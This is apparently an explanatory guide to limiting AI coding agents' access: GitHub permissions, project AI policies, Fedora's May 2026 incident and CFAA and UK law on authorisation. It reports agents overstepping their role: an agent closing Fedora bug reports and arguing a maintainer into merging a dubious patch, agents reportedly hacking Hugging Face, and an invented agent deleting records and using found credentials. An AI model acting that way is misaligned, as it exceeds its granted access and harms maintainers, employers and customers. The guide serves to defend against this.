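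GitHub suggests considering an app instead of a personal token for automated work. An app uses short-lived tokens and keeps working if the person who installed it leaves the organisation. This is useful for a build system that has to run for years, but if the app is only needed for one night, someone has to remember to remove it.

#### What the settings miss

When the owners approve an OAuth app, they approve it for every member. If they approved a coding agent for Ravi last year, Ines can connect it tonight without asking anyone. When Ines requests a fine-grained token, the owners can see which repositories and permissions it covers, but they can't see whether she or an agent will use it unless she tells them.

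These settings also don't stop an agent from using what is already on her laptop. Many developers upload code with an SSH key, a file that proves who they are. GitHub warns that a personal SSH key gives read and write access to all of its holder's own repositories, plus every repository they can reach through an organisation. Suppose Ines can write to 4 repositories of her own, 6 in the label project and 20 at her employer. An agent that finds her key while fixing a program in one of these repositories can change all 30. Her employer had no part in the project's decision and may never hear about it.

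A deploy key avoids some of this because it gives access to only one repository. But only an admin can add one, and GitHub warns that whoever holds the private key can keep using it after leaving the organisation. If Ines copies the private key to the agent's machine, the agent will still have access after she is removed from the project.

### What projects let their members delegate

Several large projects now have rules on which parts of a contribution a member may leave to an AI. These rules are mostly about people's time and responsibility, so they apply even to contributors with no special access.

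The Linux kernel's developers send each other changes by email. Each change carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the code must review all of it, sign it off and take full responsibility for it.

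Within that limit, the kernel's rules let the agent find a bug, write a test that demonstrates it, fix it, check the fix and work out which maintainers should receive it. The agent must also record anything it could not build or test, because maintainers waste time on unverified reports. Then it must stop and leave the result for the person to review, since "the assistant must never send anything itself".

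Until recently, contributors also had to mark such changes with an "Assisted-by" line, which originally named the model. Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, considered this free advertising for software companies, so he wrote the change that Corbet circulated, which replaced the model's name with "LLM". At least one maintainer was already deleting the line before accepting changes. In October, the project dropped the requirement (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*) but kept the rule on signing off. According to an account of the discussion quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still wanted to know how a contributor had made a change, but were content to read it in the covering message.

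LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, has a "human in the loop" policy that requires contributors to read everything an AI has written before they ask anyone else to look at it, and to be able to answer questions about it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, including those that post review comments. It also bars the use of AI on bugs labelled "good first issue", which the project sets aside for newcomers to learn from.

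LLVM adopted these rules after a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025. The commit that introduced them, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, requires every contribution to have a human author who attests to its value. Under the policy's "golden rule", reviewing a contribution should cost the project less than it gains by accepting it.

Fedora, a version of Linux, has a more permissive policy (Brooks, 2025, *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*). Members may use AI if they take responsibility for the result, and they must disclose its use when they submit a significant part of the AI's output unchanged. AI may help reviewers, but it may not be the sole or final judge of a contribution when the decision is a matter of opinion.

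| Project | What the agent may do | What a person has to do | Larger or exceptional uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Find, fix and test a bug; prepare the change | Review it, sign it off and send it | The rules name none |
| LLVM | Write code or text for a contributor to check | Read it first, approve each action in the project's spaces and answer questions | The project council has approved one bot, which maintains build files |
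| Fedora | Help with contributions and reviews | Vouch for the work, disclose substantial AI use and make the final judgement | Members discuss large-scale initiatives with the Fedora Council |

Under the kernel's or LLVM's rules, Ines's agent could write fixes overnight but couldn't post any until she had read them. Fedora's policy doesn't explicitly require her to approve each post, although it's hard to vouch for a fix she hasn't seen. The policy may not cover her plan at all. According to a note in Fedora's *Council Policy Proposal*, its clause on large-scale initiatives moves questions about fully automated systems outside the policy because they need different criteria. One night's work on 30 reports is probably too small to count as a large-scale initiative, but a standing agent that handles every new report might be one.

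All three projects withhold from agents the acts for which the project relies on a particular person, much as the old rule on subagents did. The difference is that a project has to take Ines's word on whether she has read the code, because the finished change looks the same either way.

### Setting the limits for one night

The safest arrangement gives the agent no role in the project. Anyone who can read a repository can make a fork, which is a separate copy under their own account, and propose changes from it. Ines can set up a GitHub account for the agent, make a fork there and create a token that covers only the fork and expires after one day. The agent should run on a machine without her SSH key.

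This token lets the agent use a separate branch for each bug, but it can't merge anything into the project's repository, close a report or publish a release. The agent also can't open a pull request there, so nothing reaches the other volunteers until Ines sends it. GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from the builds it runs on a fork's pull request, though a project can set up workflows that can access them.

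When work has to happen in the project's own repository, for example because the tests need a secret, an admin has to give the agent's account the write role and then remove most of the permissions that come with it. The admin can restrict the agent to branches whose names start with "agent/" and require an approving review before anyone merges into the main branch. The overlap rule still applies, so the agent should be able to do only what its account, the task and the project all allow.

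GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, and when Copilot writes a change, it doesn't count the approval of the person who requested it. But if Ines directs the agent through an ordinary second account, GitHub can't detect that she is behind it. She could approve the agent's changes as if a colleague had written them, and since the write role includes approving, the agent could approve hers. The rule on the main branch should therefore require approval from a named team that includes neither of them.

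Builds are the other weakness. An admin can create a token that can't change workflow files, but an existing workflow may run a test script that the agent can edit. If GitHub gives that workflow a secret, the edited script can read it. The project would still need to limit important secrets to builds of the main branch, as MonaCorp does.

#### The morning review

Suppose the agent has a fix for each of the 30 reports by morning, and a volunteer needs 20 minutes to review each fix, or 10 hours for all of them. If the project's reviewers have four hours a week between them, they will need two and a half weeks to review one night's output, and every other contributor will have to wait.

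Ines should therefore do most of the sorting herself. She might find that 12 of the fixes address the same fault, and keep the best one. She can print a few labels with each remaining fix, and drop any that she can't explain. If she sends five, the reviewers need an hour and 40 minutes. LLVM recommends that contributors write pull request descriptions themselves, which also shows whether they understand the change.

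She should answer the reviewers' questions herself too. If she pastes Ravi's objections into the agent and sends back whatever it writes, he is arguing with a program that can keep replying indefinitely. He should also be free to close a pull request without refuting every argument for it.

### The Fedora incident of May 2026

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote to a contributor and copied two of the project's mailing lists. He had noticed that the contributor's account seemed to be running an AI agent on Fedora's bug reports. In the message, which is in Fedora's mailing list archives, he called the results "kind of erratic".

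The account had assigned dozens of bug reports to itself. In Fedora, the person assigned to a report should be someone who can fix the affected package, and as far as Williamson could tell, this contributor maintained none of the packages involved. The account had closed some reports as soon as it proposed a fix to the software's original developers, long before Fedora's users could have received one. It had dismissed others as not bugs, sometimes with a comment that just repeated the report. Fedora's bug tracker had allowed all of this because the account belonged to groups with permission to do it.

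The agent had also sent changes to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. LWN, a Linux news site, describes the most serious one in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026). The agent said its patch fixed a bug that made installation fail, but the patch preserved a kernel setting that seemed unrelated to the bug. Another developer, Eric Sandeen, found from the kernel's code that the setting's value was the default anyway. When a maintainer objected, the agent replied with one justification after another until they "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix", as Williamson put it.

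The Anaconda team had reversed the change by the next day. Martin Kolman, a team member, then found that two of the agent's pull requests had gone out in Anaconda 45.5, which the team had released two days earlier. He suggested withdrawing that build and making a new one. Kevin Fenzi, another Fedora developer, removed the account from all its groups so that it could no longer reassign or close reports.

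#### The contributor's statement

The contributor told Williamson privately, and then told the mailing list, that someone had compromised his credentials and that he had not been behind the agent. He said he had regained his accounts, named his official GitHub account and promised to add a code word to anything he had personally checked.

The GitHub account was an hour old, and the new messages didn't read like the contributor's earlier ones. In the thread, also in Fedora's archives, Williamson listed three possibilities: the contributor was telling the truth, he had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled his email and was writing in his name. He said he didn't know which was true and didn't feel qualified to decide. The code word couldn't settle the question, because it appeared in a message that an attacker might have written, on a list that anyone can read.

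Some later accounts are more definite than this evidence allows. *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*, from It's FOSS, describes the account as hijacked and argues that Fedora's AI policy therefore could not apply. This argument holds only if the contributor's statement is true. If he ran the agent himself, the policy applied and made him accountable for everything it sent. Borisov's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* is more cautious and calls the compromise "alleged".

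#### Why reviewers could not tell the difference

The account had a genuine history, which LWN traced in the bug tracker back to at least 2016, long before an agent could have done such work. The tracker would have accepted the same login and displayed the same name whether the contributor, an attacker or an agent was using the account. Williamson dated the first suspicious activity to 7 April, seven weeks before he raised the alarm. On that day the account changed a bug's severity and priority for no obvious reason.

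Anaconda's reviewers had even less information, because the pull requests came from a separate GitHub account. Kolman wrote that the sender initially looked like "a new eager contributor". The replies became a bit strange after a while but stayed plausible, and the sender responded to the team's questions without starting a quarrel. Reviewers often judge newcomers by whether they respond politely and have an answer to each objection, but a language model can do both without understanding the bug.

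The motive was also unclear. Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious, but Kolman pointed out that a real attack might begin the same way. In the xz attack, discovered in 2024, someone spent years making useful contributions to a widely used compression program before inserting a back door. A reviewer who sees only harmless or mildly wrong changes can't tell a clumsy helper from someone preparing such an attack.

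The agent could not merge its own changes into Anaconda, so one of the main limits Ines would set was already in place. The limit failed because someone who could merge them gave in.

#### What Fedora changed

Fedora's engineering committee responded by making two-factor authentication compulsory for "provenpackagers", the trusted members who can change most of the distribution's packages. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The committee had previously only recommended it, and a count in gotmax23's ticket, *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?*, showed that 59 of the 114 provenpackagers had not set it up. The committee gave existing members until 22 September 2026 to comply. In decathorpe (2026), *Upcoming Change Proposal for making 2FA mandatory for all packagers*, members discussed extending the rule to all 1,376 packagers, but several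 wanted Fedora to fix long-standing problems with its login system first.

This makes it harder to steal a powerful account, but it would probably not have prevented what happened in May. One developer noted on the mailing list that the agent had worked through the bug tracker and GitHub, which don't use Fedora's login. And if the contributor had been running the agent himself, he could have supplied the second proof along with the password.

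## Establishing afterwards who authorised the agent

Fedora's developers couldn't tell from their bug tracker whether the contributor, an intruder or an agent had been using the contributor's account. Employers face the same problem when an agent works under an employee's login. Suppose 312 records disappear overnight from the furniture shop's customer table. The database log shows Marta's account, but she was asleep. She had asked her agent to merge duplicate records and left it running. Ivo, who manages the table, has to find out what happened and who is responsible.

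### What the records show

Ivo needs evidence of the grant, of any approval that followed and of the deletion itself. These records are often in different places. In this invented example, he finds the following:

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| March | Database permissions | Ivo lets Marta's account read and change the customer table, without the grant option |
| Monday, 10:20 a.m. | Company email | Ivo asks Marta to correct the addresses of customers who have moved |
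| Tuesday, 6:02 p.m. | Agent's session history | Marta asks the agent to merge duplicate customers |
| Tuesday, 6:03 p.m. | Agent's session history | Marta turns off approval prompts |
| Wednesday, 2:14:06 a.m. | Agent's session history | The agent issues a command to delete 312 records |
| Wednesday, 2:14:07 a.m. | Database log | Marta's account deletes 312 records |

The entry in the database log shows only which login the database accepted, so it would look the same if Marta had typed the command herself.

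The session history connects the deletion to the agent, but it is on Marta's laptop, where she could edit it, and so could the agent, since it runs under her account. A copy the shop keeps elsewhere would be better evidence. If the agent had used its own account, or a token naming both it and Marta, the database log alone could have identified the agent.

The history contains no approval because Marta had turned the prompts off. If she had left them on, it might show that someone at her laptop clicked "allow", but that wouldn't prove that she understood the command.

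People who share logins cause the same confusion. In January 2021, Jamie Badaczewski of National Recovery Agency (NRA), a debt-collection firm, logged in as her colleague Nicole Durenleau, at Durenleau's request. According to the Third Circuit's *NRA Group, LLC v. Nicole Durenleau* (2025), the firm fired Badaczewski ten weeks later, the day after an investigation revealed that she had used the account. In the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings* (2025), a charity had given a worker, Jude Denis, a link that opened a board member's email without the member's password. A log that listed only accounts would have identified anyone using the link as the board member.

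### Four questions in order

Ivo can use the records to answer four questions:

1. **Who gave the agent access?** Marta did, by running it under her login.
2. **What was she entitled to give?** She could change the table herself, but Ivo hadn't given her the right to share that access. His email asked her to correct addresses and didn't mention duplicates or agents.
3. **What did she instruct?** She told the agent to merge duplicates and let it work without asking her.
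4. **What did the agent add?** It decided which records were duplicates. Suppose 40 of the 312 belonged to different people with the same name.

If Ivo starts with the last question, the whole incident looks like the agent's mistake, and he may never ask whether Marta should have given it access to the table. The first question can also have a surprising answer, as at PocketOS, where nobody had given the agent the token it used.

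The answers also matter legally. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding their authorised access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Courts interpret it the same way in criminal and civil cases, so when NRA sued its two employees under the CFAA, it was in effect asking the court to treat their conduct as a federal crime.

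### Who accessed the system

The CFAA applies to people and organisations, so a court first has to decide whose access it is judging. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in August 2026.

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Ropes & Gray report that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon also sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

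In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, regardless of what the account holders had allowed.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." They concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't access them, because its servers never communicate with Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

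The judges decided the case on access, so they did not settle whether Amazon's refusal outweighs its customers' permission, and they left open claims under other laws. The ruling concerned a preliminary order, so it is a judgment about Amazon's chances of winning, not a final verdict. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (2026). The court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

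Under this reasoning, Marta herself accessed the customer table, because her agent runs on her laptop and uses her connection. Lena's mail agent may be different. If its maker connects to the mail service from its own servers, the maker's position is less like Perplexity's. Cooley points out that a court could find that the AI company itself accessed the system if the servers communicated directly or the company had greater control.

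### What the user was entitled to give

Once a court has decided that Marta accessed the table, it must decide whether she was authorised. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a woman's licence plate in a law-enforcement database. His account could run such searches, but his department allowed them only for police work.

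The Court held, by six votes to three, that Van Buren had not exceeded his authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as certain files or databases. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. Van Buren was allowed to access the licence-plate records, so he didn't violate this part of the statute, even though his purpose was corrupt.

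The Court did not decide whether closing a gate takes a technical barrier, such as a password check, or whether a contract or workplace policy is enough. Commentary in Lawfare points to one of the Court's footnotes as a hint that authentication could be the test, but the footnote doesn't settle the question.

#### Passwords shared against policy

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took up the question in the NRA case. Durenleau was at home with COVID when the firm discovered that a Wyoming licence had expired and that it had to pay a $250 fine that day. The chief executive emailed her to say that she had to get it fixed and that how she did it was her problem. She couldn't remember the password for the licensing system, so she gave Badaczewski her work login. Badaczewski opened a spreadsheet called "My Passwords.xlsx" and sent Durenleau the details.

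NRA's rules forbade employees to share passwords "for any reason". The Third Circuit agreed that the women had broken the rules but held that they had not broken the CFAA, because both were employees whom NRA had authorised to use its computers and neither had hacked anything. It ruled that a current employee doesn't violate the CFAA by breaching a computer-use policy unless there is evidence of "code-based hacking".

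The court amended its opinion in October 2025 without changing the holding, according to the law firm Proskauer. Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The ruling stands, but the denial doesn't mean the Supreme Court agrees with it, and courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow it.

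The case is close to Marta's, since she also let something else use her login to get work done. If her company had a policy against connecting agents to customer data, breaking it would probably not violate the CFAA in the Third Circuit. But Badaczewski was an employee with her own permission to use NRA's computers, while the agent has no permission of its own, so the case helps Marta only if the court treats the agent as her tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's assistant.

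An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *United States v. Nosal* (2016), shows why it matters who is using a login. Three people left a company to start a rival, and the company cancelled their credentials. They persuaded a colleague who still worked there to let them use hers. The court upheld their convictions because she couldn't restore the permission that the company had withdrawn. If Marta lent her login to a dismissed colleague so that he could run his own agent on the customer table, her consent wouldn't be a defence for him either.

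#### When the owner withdraws permission

In the Eddings case, an employer gave permission and then failed to withdraw it. After about a week at the charity, Denis quit in a dispute over her job. A month later she began reading a board member's email, and her friend Frances Eddings used the documents Denis found to demand $150,000 in wages for Denis and a 25% fee for herself. A jury convicted both women under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

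The Third Circuit overturned Eddings's conviction in December 2025, over a dissent. The court reasoned that only an employer can give an employee authorisation, so only the employer can take it away. Denis's resignation was her own act, so it didn't end her authorisation. The charity had no contract linking access to employment and did nothing to withdraw its permission until it disabled the link. She didn't get in again after that.

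Eddings had argued for an even narrower rule, under which the charity would have had to lock Denis out to withdraw permission. The court rejected this, writing that access "is neither necessary nor sufficient for authorization." An employer might be able to withdraw permission just by sending an email.

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to an outside company. Power Ventures ran a social network and used Facebook members' accounts to promote it, at first with Facebook's implied permission. Power carried on after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address.

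The court held that Power could be liable because Facebook had explicitly revoked its permission. It explained why the members' consent wasn't enough with the example of someone who wants to borrow a friend's jewellery from a safe deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun. As Seyfarth Shaw's *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016) recounts, a borrower the bank has barred needs permission from both the bank and the friend. In its amended opinion, which Justia lists as *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), the Ninth Circuit also said that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself for liability, and that using a third party to regain access does not avoid liability.

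*Power Ventures* is still good law. The Ninth Circuit distinguished it in *Amazon v. Perplexity* because Power had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's own system, and the earlier judges had assumed without much analysis that this counted as access. An agent company would therefore take a considerable risk if it connected from its own servers after the system's owner had told it to stop, even if an employee had clicked "Allow".

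Under these cases, the wording of an owner's message matters. If Ivo writes, "Please don't use agents on the customer table," he is setting a rule for how Marta uses access she still has, which resembles NRA's password policy. If he writes, "You may no longer use the customer table," he is withdrawing the access, and she could violate the CFAA by letting the agent continue, even though her login still works. But if that message arrives after she has gone to bed, it would be hard to show that she intended to disobey it.

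### What the user instructed and what the agent added

Under *Van Buren*, an employee who is authorised to open the customer table doesn't become a hacker by opening it for a bad reason. Marta's instruction to merge duplicates, which Ivo hadn't requested, therefore makes little difference to whether she was authorised to access the table.

It could matter more under another part of the CFAA, which covers people who send a command and intentionally cause damage without authorisation, and where an open account is not a complete defence. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had sabotaged his employer's systems with the access his job gave him. If Marta had told the agent to destroy the customer list, she could be in a similar position. But she asked it to remove duplicates, so the loss of 40 genuine records looks like an accident.

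The hardest cases involve access that the agent found for itself. Suppose Marta's login couldn't open the table, and the agent got in with the connection string from a colleague's backup script. Nobody had given Marta that string to use, so the agent's success doesn't show that she was authorised. But the CFAA also requires intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites the Justice Department's rule that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That would be difficult if Marta didn't know the string existed, but much easier if she had told the agent to use any password it could find.

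The same gap appeared on a larger scale in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate that the reports would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA to deal with these hacks.

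Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees, arguing that after several such incidents, AI companies can no longer say they didn't know what their agents might do. This argument has some force, and it would apply to Marta if her agent had already searched for passwords on an earlier job. But knowing that an agent might break in somewhere looks more like carelessness than intent, and other areas of law are better suited to deal with carelessness.

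### The British test

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, authorisation depends more directly on who was entitled to give permission. Under section 17, a person's access to data is unauthorised if they aren't entitled to control access of that kind and don't have consent from someone who is. To convict under section 1, prosecutors must also prove that the person knew the access was unauthorised.

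The House of Lords explained the test in 1999 in an extradition case, *Ex parte Allison*. An employee of American Express in Florida was allowed to look up the customer accounts assigned to her, but she also opened others and passed the details to people who used them to withdraw money from cash machines. The judges held that her access to those other accounts was unauthorised, even though her computer had let her open them, because permission to view some accounts didn't extend to others of the same type.

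A British court would therefore ask what kind of access Ivo had consented to, not just what Marta's login could open. Section 17 counts changing and erasing data as forms of access, so someone with permission to read a table doesn't necessarily have consent to delete from it. Marta had permission to change the customer table, which helps her, but it is much less clear whether this amounted to consent for deletions that an agent selected while she slept.

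The Act also covers people who cause an unauthorised act without doing it themselves. Under section 3, someone who knows an act is unauthorised can commit an offence by being reckless about whether it will make data unreliable. That could apply to a user who knows the owner has forbidden agents and starts one anyway. Marta could reply that Ivo never mentioned agents, so she didn't know she lacked his consent.

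### What the employee may have breached anyway

In the United States, an employee who lets an agent in through an open account will often not have broken the hacking law. But she may have broken her employer's rules, her contract or a duty she owes her employer. In the NRA case, the Third Circuit suggested that employers could bring claims for breach of contract, fraud and negligence.

These claims need proof of their own. NRA accused the women of breaching their duty of loyalty, but the court found no breach under Pennsylvania law. The women had shared the passwords to solve the firm's licensing problem, and had neither competed with the firm nor used its information for themselves. Marta was also trying to do her job, so a claim of disloyalty against her would probably fail too.

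Her duty to stay within her actual authority is more relevant. If the shop could show that she knew she wasn't allowed to hand the table to an agent, and that doing so caused the loss, it could plausibly claim the cost of restoring the records. But employers are more likely to discipline or dismiss an employee than to sue. Badaczewski lost her job over conduct that the court called benign.

Users can also be liable to the owners of outside systems. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote to its August ruling that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is "off the hook".

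LinkedIn's older dispute with the data company hiQ is an example of what a contract claim can achieve. hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn profiles was not access without authorisation under the CFAA. Ropes & Gray note that a lower court later found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a judgment for LinkedIn that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

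### When the employer is bound or has to pay

The shop may also have obligations to people outside it. Suppose one of the 40 customers whose records the agent wrongly deleted had paid for a sofa. The shop still has to deliver it, because its contract with her doesn't depend on who gave which program access to the table. PocketOS's customers were in the same position as the shop when people arrived to collect cars they had booked.

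The agent might also make a new contract. If Marta asks it to reorder packaging and it orders 4,000 boxes instead of 400, the supplier will want to be paid. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviews the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, and the supplier can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. Marta's login is therefore useful evidence that the order came from her.

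It also binds the shop if she had actual or apparent authority. If she regularly orders packaging, the supplier can probably hold the shop to the contract. If she has only a company email address and has never bought anything, the railcar case suggests that the supplier can't. The shop may also become bound later by ratification, which means accepting what someone did on its behalf without authority. If Ivo learns about the order and the shop starts using the extra boxes, it can hardly claim that it never agreed to them.

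Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, an employer is liable to outsiders for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of her job. An employee can be within that scope even when she breaks a rule, as long as she is doing the employer's work. If Marta carelessly lets the agent email customers' addresses to a stranger, the shop may have to compensate the customers even if it had banned agents. The shop would have a better defence if she had been using the agent for a business of her own.

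This route works only if Marta did something wrong, such as failing to take reasonable care. If she took every sensible precaution and the agent still disclosed the addresses, the customers could argue that the shop itself was negligent, for example because it gave her account more access than she needed. Blaming the software is unlikely to help. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about a fare.

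After paying a customer or supplier, the shop may try to recover the money from Marta. It would then have to show what it had told her about passing on her access. Ivo has found only two messages, one giving her permission to change the table and one asking her to correct some addresses. Marta can fairly say that neither ruled out using an agent.
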